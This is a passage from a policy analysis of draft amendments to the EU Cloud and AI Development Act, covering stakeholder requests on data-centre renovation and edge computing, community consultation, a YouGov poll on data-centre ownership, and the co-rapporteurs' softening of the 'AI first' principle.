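- include the renovation of existing data centres and telecoms buildings;
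- add a definition of "cloud computing infrastructure" that covers edge nodes, which are small computing sites close to users;
- consider provider diversity and European control when choosing strategic projects under Article 14.

The association presents its approach as neutral between technologies and locations, but it wants edge computing to take priority over policies that concentrate capacity in zones. It also wants financial support for converting telecoms networks into cloud platforms. Both requests would favour its members, who already own many suitable buildings. The argument for renovation is still sound, since a telephone exchange may already have a building and a network connection. Edge nodes would be less useful for training large AI models, which usually takes many chips in one place.

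The co-rapporteurs share the concern about large companies but propose a different remedy. They want European companies to have effective access to land and infrastructure. They also want local people to take part before governments designate a zone, and host communities to share the benefits. Consultation could delay new capacity in the short term, but it might prevent longer delays later if residents would otherwise go to court.

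Cattan cites a YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group People vs Big Tech as evidence that the public wants such changes. The poll covered France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Depending on the country, 74% to 87% of people wanted local communities to have a vote on new data centres, and 60% to 80% wanted limits on Big Tech companies owning them. The results are relevant to where data centres go and who owns them, but they provide little evidence about support for the assurance levels.

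### The "AI first" principle

The co-rapporteurs also want CADA to promote AI less strongly than the Commission proposes. Under Article 5, new Experience and Acceleration Centres would help small companies and public bodies adopt cloud and AI technologies in line with an "AI first" principle. Under this principle, organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make important decisions. Amendment 80 would instead have the centres promote AI where it is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate" to the user's needs.

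If a town asked a centre for help with planning applications, the Commission's wording would have the town start by assuming that AI was worth considering. The amendment would instead require the centre to find evidence first that AI suited the task, and an ordinary database might be enough.

The draft is inconsistent on "AI first", which it keeps in Article 7's requirements for national strategies but deletes from the corresponding recital. It adds that these strategies should take account of verified grid capacity, expected power demand and local water supplies. Connect Europe responds to the same power shortage by asking for affordable low-carbon electricity and predictable grid connections. The two requests are compatible, but under the co-rapporteurs' version a government that could not secure more power would have to slow its AI plans.
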